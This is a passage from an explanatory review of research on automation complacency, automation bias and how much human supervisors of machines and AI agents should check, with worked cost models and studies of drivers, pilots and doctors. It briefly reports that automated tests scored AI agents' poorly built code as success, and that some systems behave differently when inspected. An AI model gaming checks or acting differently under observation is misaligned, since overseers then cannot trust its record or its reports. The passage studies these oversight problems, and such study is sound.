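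Most of the time the machine is working properly, so an outdated picture does no harm. The supervisor has saved some effort by skipping a check, which makes skipping the next one more likely, and the loop starts again with a little less attention than before. Parasuraman and Manzey borrow the term "learned carelessness" for this. If the machine fails, the supervisor is likely to miss the failure or to follow wrong advice, which the review treats as a closely related error. If the supervisor does notice a failure, a second loop starts, in which trust drops and checking increases.

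The model explains why people with only one job caught almost everything in 1993, since nothing competed for their attention. It also explains why automation of varying reliability kept people alert, since each stretch of poor performance interrupted the uneventful experience that feeds the first loop, and why monitoring improved after a failure. But Parasuraman and Manzey built the model around these results, so the fit is not an independent test of it. The model also gives no quantities, so a plant manager could not use it to predict how many uneventful hours undo the effect of one failure.

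According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. This may be because practice with a machine that works adds to the experience that drives the model's first loop. Experts may even start out relying on automation more. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who use automation all the time, trusted and relied on it more than students did. This doesn't show that the pilots were complacent, because they may have had better reason to rely on it.

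### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

The model treats the amount of work a machine does as one source of complacency, so a failure should do more damage when the machine has been doing more. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it took over later stages of a task or did more within a stage. Hospital software, for instance, might flag an abnormal symptom, then suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and finally deliver the drug.

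They found, as expected, that more automation went with better performance and less workload while everything worked, and with worse performance when the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 when the automation failed, where 1 means that performance always rose with more automation and −1 that it always fell. The −0.34 comes from nine experiments, in five of which performance tended to fall as automation increased.

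The harm seemed greatest when a system went from analyzing information to choosing actions. In experiments that spanned this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though only two of the experiments appear to have contributed to that figure. All of these correlations use ranks, so they measure how consistently performance fell, not by how much.

It is also unclear how much of this is complacency. After a breakdown, people in these experiments had to do the job themselves. They may have done it badly because they had stopped checking, but also because they were out of practice or had lost track of the process, as Bainbridge's operators did. In the pooled experiments, people with more automation tended to know less about the state of the system, which suggests that losing track played some part, but this result was weaker and less consistent.

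Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed nuclear power crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with different degrees of computer support. With more support, the crews were no worse at handling failures, their workload did not fall, and their awareness of the situation improved. In an earlier article, Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted that simple experiments could predict performance in complex plants, which they regard as different in kind from those experiments.

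Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed while the computer support kept working, so the support could be expected to help the crew. The experiment measured awareness by having operators say which readings mattered, which someone who knows the plant can do without having noticed whether a particular valve was open or closed. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. The operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased.

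The point about the valve is the strongest of these, though Skraaning and Jamieson answered in 2024 that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because automation often does harm while working exactly as designed, on bad data from a sensor. In 2009 a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 to cut the thrust on approach, and the crew noticed the falling speed too late. But the nuclear crews did not face misleading automation. Their results are good evidence that more support need not make experts less vigilant while the support works, but weak evidence about what happens when it goes wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces.

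### Drivers over weeks and months

Hardly any of these experiments lasted more than a few hours. If uneventful experience increases complacency, complacency should keep growing for much longer, and researchers can test this by studying drivers. Many new cars offer partial automation, which steers within the lane and keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

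The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lend people partly automated cars for a month and film them driving. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they were at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers arrived at these figures by redoing their work after they found errors in how they had coded the video. The figures are rough because there were only ten drivers, and the multiple of 17 may partly reflect how rarely anyone let go of the wheel in the first days.

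Even so, a vigilance decrement wears off with rest. Drivers who go home every night and are still less attentive in the fourth week than in the first are probably responding to what they have learned about the car.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further studies, with less consistent results. In the first, 29 people drove the same model of Volvo for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year project, so the researchers analyzed the drivers as three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups did so more often in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group did not change, but its members were already distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system.

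The researchers could not tell whether the software explained the difference, because they had also recruited the third group differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. These drivers may have become comfortable with it within days, which a comparison between two halves of a month would not detect. In the laboratory, people had become comfortable with a system within twenty minutes.

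The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot checked whether they were attentive by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers set off 3,858 warnings over just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on.

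Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and how little they had to do for the sensor to register their hands. The rise in reminders does not by itself prove inattention, since about half of all warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The video is better evidence, because it shows that in the seconds around each warning, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often as the month went on. They also let go again sooner after a warning stopped. Drivers differed a great deal, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts.

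Other research on drivers is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not. The results may differ partly because of how long people had used the system, since a single session in an unfamiliar car would miss a change that takes weeks.

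The third part of Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, that performance suffers, is harder to establish for drivers. IIHS (2024) reported that crash records and insurance data gave little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years. Inattentive driving may be canceling out a real benefit, or the technology may never have had much benefit. The records can't distinguish between these explanations because they rarely show where the driver was looking.

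## When checking less is reasonable

Drivers who look away more often after a month with a partly automated car may be complacent, or they may have learned that the car needs less watching than they first thought. We can't tell which without working out how much checking the risk warrants.

### How often an ideal supervisor would look

In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that their colleagues had skipped this step, inferring that people looked too seldom because they missed failures in experiments. A supervisor with several displays can't look at all of them at once. Even one who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking at one gauge when another goes wrong, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" blamed operators for behavior that "may rather be the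 fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

One proposal is to judge people by how often they check each display. An ideal supervisor would set that rate according to how quickly the display changes, how likely it is to show a failure, how much effort checking takes, and how much harm a missed failure would do. Under this standard, someone who checks less often than the ideal supervisor is complacent, and someone who checks more often is too skeptical.

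A short calculation shows how much such a supervisor can miss. Suppose that a failure stays visible on a gauge for ten seconds, and that other work lets the supervisor glance at the gauge only at random moments, on average s times every ten seconds. The chance that no glance falls within the ten seconds is e^(−s). If a glance costs c in neglected work, a missed failure costs L, and the chance that a failure begins in any ten-second period is p, then

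average cost per period = s × c + p × L × e^(−s)

More glances raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when e^(−s), the share of failures missed, equals c / (p × L). If a glance costs $1 (c), a miss costs $10,000 (L) and a failure begins in one period in 1,000 (p), the ideal supervisor misses 10 percent of failures. If a failure begins in one period in 5,000, the ideal supervisor misses half of them, and below one in 10,000 the ideal supervisor doesn't look at all.

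In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a standard of this kind for a flight simulation in which a computer handled one of several tasks. Their model scored how each participant divided their attention, and the best-scoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This would make sense if people could look at regular intervals. Someone who looks every ten seconds will see every fault that lasts ten seconds, whether the computer misses two of them or seven, and gains nothing by looking more often.

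When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with steady, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than the others, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made it less efficient, so the researchers doubted that it explained the poor monitoring. The improvement could also have come from practice at handling several tasks at once, which might have hidden a growing neglect of the gauges.

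Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes two ways to set a standard for checking without a full model. One is to compare how often the same people look with and without the automation, as the study of air traffic controllers did. But a good aid makes some looking unnecessary, so the amount people do without it isn't necessarily the right amount with it. The other is to choose a task for which researchers know exactly which checks are needed. In one experiment, a computer diagnosed faults in a simulated plant, and anyone who didn't look up all the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis had not fully verified it. The experiment could not show whether full verification was worth the time.

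Outside the laboratory, people usually can't work out the ideal rate of checking, because they don't know the chance of a failure. That is a good reason to be slow to blame someone for a single miss. Another is that nobody can keep up uninterrupted attention, as *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues. But the operator of the experimental car in Tempe looked away for 26.5 seconds at a stretch, which is too long for a driver by any plausible standard.

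### A rule for when checking pays

Manufacturers face a simpler version of the problem when they decide whether to test the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a rule, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with his examples. The manufacturer divides the cost of testing one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, then compares the result with the share of parts that are defective. It tests every part if the share is greater than the result and none if the share is smaller.

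In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing every circuit would have saved money if more than 1 in 100 was defective. Only 1.5 in 10,000 were, so the company lost nearly 30 cents per circuit, or about $18 on a set with 60 of them. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store did best to check them all.

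Deming assumed that a test finds every defect. A person supervising a machine will miss some failures, which makes each check worth less. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the system has failed, d is the chance that the check catches the failure, L is the loss it would then prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $1, a failure costs $10,000, and a check catches half of all failures. Checking then pays as long as the system fails more often than once in 5,000 runs.

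A supervisor who wants to stop checking therefore needs evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. If the rate is p, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the supervisor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1 in 5,000 takes 15,000 runs without a failure. Someone who approves 50 of an AI agent's actions a day would need 300 working days to reach that number.

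The requirement depends on how good the checks are.

| Share of failures a check catches | Checking pays above a failure rate of | Clean runs needed before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A supervisor whose checks catch only a tenth of failures can stop after a fifth as many clean runs as one whose checks catch half. This is correct, because less effective checks are worth less, but it can lead people to the wrong conclusion. If the system fails once in 2,000 runs, a check that catches half of the failures saves $2.50 on average, and one that catches a tenth saves 50 cents. If each check costs $1, only the more careful one is worth doing. A supervisor who only ever skims will conclude that checking isn't worth the trouble, even though careful checking would be.

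Requiring 95 percent confidence is also a choice. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would estimate the rate at about 1 in 5,000 after 5,000 clean runs, and could reasonably stop checking then if a mistake would be easy to reverse. Even 5,000 runs is far more experience than participants in the laboratory studies had when they started checking less.

### How experience hides failures

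These figures are reliable only if someone finds out whenever a run fails. In Deming's factory someone does, because his rule requires the company to test every finished product, and a bad part makes the product fail that test. Supervisors of automated systems often learn of a failure only if they notice it themselves, and they count the failures they miss as successes.

If a system fails in 1 percent of runs, it fails about 10 times in 1,000. A supervisor who catches half of those failures sees 5 and estimates the failure rate at 0.5 percent. One who catches a tenth sees 1 and estimates it at 0.1 percent. The careless supervisor's system therefore appears five times as reliable, even though the two systems are identical.

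A supervisor who puts that estimate into the rule makes the error worse. Supervisors notice only the failures their checks catch, so the rate they observe is already an estimate of p × d, and multiplying it by d again adjusts for missed failures twice. At an estimated failure rate of 0.1 percent, a check that catches a tenth of failures appears to save $1, the same as it costs, but at the true rate of 1 percent it saves $10.

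A supervisor can still use noticed failures to decide whether to keep checking, as long as they treat the rate of noticed failures as an estimate of p × d, not of p. In the example, checking is no longer worthwhile when p × d falls below 1 in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 runs without a noticed failure, however good the checks are. If a supervisor who catches a tenth of failures stops after 3,000 runs without noticing one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

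More cursory checks make the system's record look better, which gives the supervisor another reason to check less. This adds to the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model, in which each skipped check that does no harm encourages the next. To break the loop, someone has to find out how many failures the ordinary checks miss, for instance by checking a random sample of runs much more thoroughly. SPC for Excel warns that even where Deming's rule favors no inspection, a company should still test enough parts to know that the supplier's quality is stable.

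Automatic checks can hide failures too. *ai agents and painted facades*, an essay on testing AI agents, cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use because it was poorly tested, badly formatted or otherwise low in quality. Automated tests had scored this code as a success. A team that judged its agents by such scores would overestimate how often their work was fit to use.

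Luck can mislead people in the same way even when no machine is involved. In May 2015 a train nearly hit a team of British track workers near Doncaster. Earlier that day they had walked back safely from their work site along a line open to trains, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. Aerossurance reports that the whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. One safe walk is very weak evidence about a danger that might kill someone once in thousands of walks.

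The same article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and accepted it. The track workers seem to have misjudged it, which in terms of the rule means they had the wrong value for p. A person who knows the failure rate and still doesn't check must think that the loss is small or that checking takes too much time or effort, so better information about the system's reliability won't change their mind.

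### Where the rule stops working

The 3/n bound applies only to future runs that resemble the past ones. Even if all 73 of the Tempe operator's earlier loops had been free of failures, they would have shown only that the car failed on fewer than about 4 percent of such loops. They would not have shown how it would handle situations that had not come up. A supervisor should go back to checking when the situation is new, but that can be hard to notice when the road, the screen and the task look the same as before.

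The system can also change. For factory quality control, Baudin (2017) recommends skipping inspection only for qualified parts from a trusted supplier, and giving new items full inspection until there is reason to relax. By that standard, a software update should at least partly reset the count of clean runs. How much of the old record still applies depends on what changed, which the supervisor may not know. A company that replaces the model behind its AI agent every few months may never collect 15,000 clean runs from any one version, particularly if each run is a long task.

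Another problem arises when the possible loss has no clear limit. Suppose one run in a million causes a loss of $10 billion. This adds $10,000 to the average cost of every run, but 15,000 runs will almost always pass without such a loss. For the same $1 check that catches half of failures, the break-even rate is now 1 in 5 billion, and a supervisor would need 15 billion clean runs before stopping the checks. Past performance can't settle such a case. The average is also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt a company or kill people, since no number of successful runs makes up for it. In such cases it may be more practical to limit what the system can do.

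Many failures can also have a single cause. Suppose the main danger to a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars is a faulty map update that would affect every car on the same day. After 15 days without trouble, the fleet has completed 15,000 car-days, which seems to meet the requirement, but it has had only 15 chances to fail. Those 15 days are consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in five per day. When failures share a cause, checking a few cars closely can be worthwhile even if checking every car is impractical, because finding the fault in one car can prevent failures in the other 999.

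Some systems behave differently when they are inspected, so their clean records do not show how they would behave if the checks stopped. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) builds the possibility of such a difference into a model of firms and regulators.

The rule also ignores whether the person who does the checking is the one who would be harmed without it. The Tempe operator would have borne all the boredom and effort of watching an uneventful road, while most of the loss fell on the pedestrian. A supervisor who weighs only their own effort and losses can follow the rule and still check far too little for everyone else's good. *Inattention to Rare Events*, an economic model of people who can process only a limited amount of information, compares the attention they choose to give to unlikely events with the amount that would be best for society.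 It predicts that people will be unprepared for an improbable event if the right response has little to do with what they normally do. An emergency takeover fits that description. On this account, being unprepared can be a sensible way to use limited attention, which makes it a problem for whoever designs the job as much as for the person doing it.

### Systems that outperform their supervisors

If a machine is better at a task than its human supervisor, the supervisor may have nothing useful to add. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, writing about machine-learning tools that help with decisions such as sentencing. They cited evidence that expertise and training do little to prevent complacency, and concluded that nobody can eliminate it and that designers have to work around it.

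They saw three ways to do so. One is to use a tool so obviously flawed that people keep thinking for themselves. Another is to split a decision into parts, so that the machine handles some alone and people have real work to do on the rest. The third is to wait until the machine is substantially better than a skilled person before using it for anything dangerous or important. Complacency might then be common, but it would hardly matter because the machine would rarely be wrong. For example, few drivers monitor their automatic transmission or need to. In many cases, Zerilli and colleagues would even keep people from changing the machine's answers, since people who intervene also introduce errors.

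This last point is easy to express in numbers. If a machine is wrong in a share m of cases, and its supervisor corrects a share h of its errors but wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers, then

share of wrong decisions = m × (1 − h) + (1 − m) × f

Suppose the machine errs in 1 percent of cases and the supervisor corrects 30 percent of those errors. If the supervisor also wrongly overrules 1 percent of the correct answers, the two together are wrong in about 1.7 percent of cases, and the machine would do better alone. Supervision helps if the supervisor overrules only 0.1 percent of the correct answers, because the combined error rate is then about 0.8 percent.

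The formula also shows a weakness in the argument, because the supervisor's own error rate isn't part of the formula. A doctor who is wrong in 5 percent of cases when working alone can still improve on a machine that is wrong in 1 percent, by correcting some of the machine's mistakes and otherwise accepting its answers. This depends on whether the two make different mistakes and whether the doctor can tell when to step in. A test showing that a machine is more accurate than a person therefore doesn't establish that it is more accurate than the two together.

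Zerilli and colleagues also tend to treat "better than human" and "nearly perfect" as the same threshold, although the two can differ widely. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a group of legal experts. That is an impressive lead, but the software was still wrong in a quarter of cases. If people are bad at a task, a machine can outperform them and still make mistakes worth catching. Under the cost rule, whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm the failure does and whether the check would find it, not on how well a person would have done.

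Unreliable systems can probably cause complacency too. In the 1993 experiment, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 faults caught no more of its misses than people whose computer missed 2. May and colleagues found that people detected failures better when automation was less reliable, but still not as well as when they monitored by hand. A visibly flawed tool may keep people more alert, but designers can't rely on that effect.

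People also want more from a decision than accuracy. *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* (2019), a chapter in a book on regulating algorithms, separates worries about how a machine reaches its decisions from worries about the results. A defendant may want a judge who can listen and give reasons, even if software would be right slightly more often. This is a reason to involve a person, but that person needs the time and authority to decide, which someone hired only to watch for errors may not have.

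Someone also has to show that the machine is better, and check again as conditions change. Zerilli and colleagues mention a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., that went into use in 2004. No one successfully challenged it in court for 14 years, because people assumed that somebody had validated it properly.

Their favorite example avoids much of this difficulty. New Zealand's public accident insurer receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. In 2018 it was preparing to let software approve simple claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, without staff review. The software could not decline a claim and passed anything complicated or incomplete to staff, so a mistake might cost the insurer a payment or delay a claim. The insurer had reduced L, the loss from an unnoticed failure, and could reasonably leave the simple approvals unchecked even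 if the software was sometimes wrong.

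## Automation bias, or following a machine against the evidence

The New Zealand insurer could let software approve simple claims unchecked because a mistake cost little. Where mistakes are more serious, software usually only gives advice, and a person decides. That person may still follow wrong advice, even with all the evidence on the screen.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against the evidence. A complacent supervisor stops checking the evidence, whereas someone with automation bias checks it, or easily could, but defers to the machine. The two overlap because both involve attention.

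A person can follow a machine that turns out to be wrong without being biased. A doctor may weigh their own reading against that of a machine with a better record, reasonably choose the machine's, and happen to be wrong. Most experiments record only the final answer, so it's hard to tell this kind of judgment from thoughtless copying.

### Omission and commission errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began studying automation bias in the 1990s, with cockpits in mind. They distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though contrary evidence was available. Omission errors can also come from complacency, since a person can miss the problem either by never looking at a gauge or by seeing the reading and taking the lack of an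 alert to mean that nothing was wrong.

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulation, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid monitored the instruments, announced events and recommended what to do. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid 65 percent of the time.

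Professional pilots did no better in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. The study also included a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, and the pilots who received it shut down the engine. That choice is defensible, because ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing a healthy engine. But many of the pilots later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, which suggests that they had not shut down the engine as a precaution after weighing the conflicting readings.

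### Doctors and wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments are about medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how 27 radiologists responded to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

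| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Their experience helped, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

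The figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy compared with no suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 80 percent of the cases correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 60 percentage points. If they would have rated only 50 percent correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 30 points and the right ones raised it by 30. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

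*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false markings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. So bad advice can make people perform worse than they would have alone, though 30 readings per group may be too few to detect a modest effect on the experts.

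Doctors also make commission errors in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a commentary on language models in medicine, cites a study of machine-read heart traces that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians could have checked the machine's reading against the trace, but they accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

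In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps hospital clinicians spot the wrong ones. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without, across 13 US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the clinicians' own baseline. Predictions that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse this loss of accuracy.

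Training has not prevented the problem either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

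Doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those who saw the altered ones. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group received good advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

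Doctors may not defer to machines more than to other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty rejecting confident advice, although a machine can repeat the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

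### How a wrong label can produce its own support

In these experiments the doctors usually had one chance at each case. Letting them see how the patients fared might give better evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) did this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

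Physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own choices help explain why they kept believing the label. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, because more of them got the drug. A physician who kept only a rough count of recoveries would have seen the pattern the label predicted. To discover that the label was wrong, physicians had to compare recoveries among treated patients across the two groups.

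That account doesn't cover the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70 percent of patients in each group recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated the drug at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest, when the correct rating was zero for both. They had again treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often, in 78 percent of cases against 37 percent, so they had seen more of them take the drug and get better. People easily mistake this kind of coincidence for an effect, and physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug higher.

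Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the deference may have been reasonable. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications, these doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. This is a good defense of the early decisions but a less convincing one of the final ratings, in which the physicians judged what the drug had done for patients whose outcomes they had just seen. However, the experiment had no comparison group with labels from a human expert, and an earlier version, with members of the public and no mention of AI, produced the same pattern. The experiments therefore show that a wrong label can outweigh evidence, but not that a label from an AI does so more than any other.

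### A machine that gets steadily worse

Someone who oversees a machine also has to notice when its performance declines. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with heart sounds. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents, who practice under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors, though the researchers call them all physicians.

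Each participant listened to 40 recordings, in four blocks of ten, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and saw the sound displayed as a moving graph. The researchers told them the AI system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something had broken.

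Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half first classified the recording on their own, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The second procedure was meant to make people test the machine's answer against an opinion they had already formed.

Average final accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants were right only when they overruled the machine, and they followed it the other 42 percent of the time.

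Judging first did not produce the benefit the researchers had predicted. In the last block, that group's final answers were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The judge-first group's unaided answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, and more accurate than their final ones, so they had sometimes worked out the right answer and then changed it to match the machine. With only 24 people in each group, the gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

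Only six participants (12.5 percent) mentioned, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 percent said they had noticed a change. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants also became less confident in their own answers. In the judge-first group, confidence fell even before they saw the recommendation, although their unaided accuracy had not changed. They seem to have blamed themselves for at least some of their disagreements with the system.

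That conclusion was sensible if the machine was 96 percent accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the two make their mistakes independently. The probability that the machine is right and the doctor is wrong is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the probability of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. So when they disagree, the machine is six times as likely to be right. If the machine's accuracy has dropped to 50 percent, the doctor is four times as likely to be right, but a doctor who still relies on the old figure will mistakenly defer to the machine.

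A doctor who isn't told the right answers can rely only on the number of disagreements with the machine. The doctor in this example would expect about 3 in the first block, 4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the fourth. The first three numbers are so close that few people would detect a trend. The jump to 8 should have been noticeable, but it came only in the last ten recordings.

The study has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so the effects of falling reliability are mixed with those of time and practice, although tiredness is an unlikely explanation because unaided accuracy stayed steady. The mismatched graph appeared only in the block where the machine was always wrong, so we can't tell whether the graph or the machine's errors mattered more. The accuracy of real systems seldom falls from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues point out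 that doctors in a clinic would know more about the patient but have less time.

A slower or steadier failure could be harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. The doctors who used it saw one patient at a time, which makes an error rate hard to discover.

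### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a statistical model's advice even when it is better than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people became less willing to rely on a model after watching it make forecasts, including mistakes, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found such an aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics. But in a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, members of the public followed advice more readily when they believed it came from an algorithm, though experts did not.

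Aversion may explain why access to GPT-4 did little to improve doctors' diagnostic scores in a well-known trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let some of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference materials. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. They may also have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

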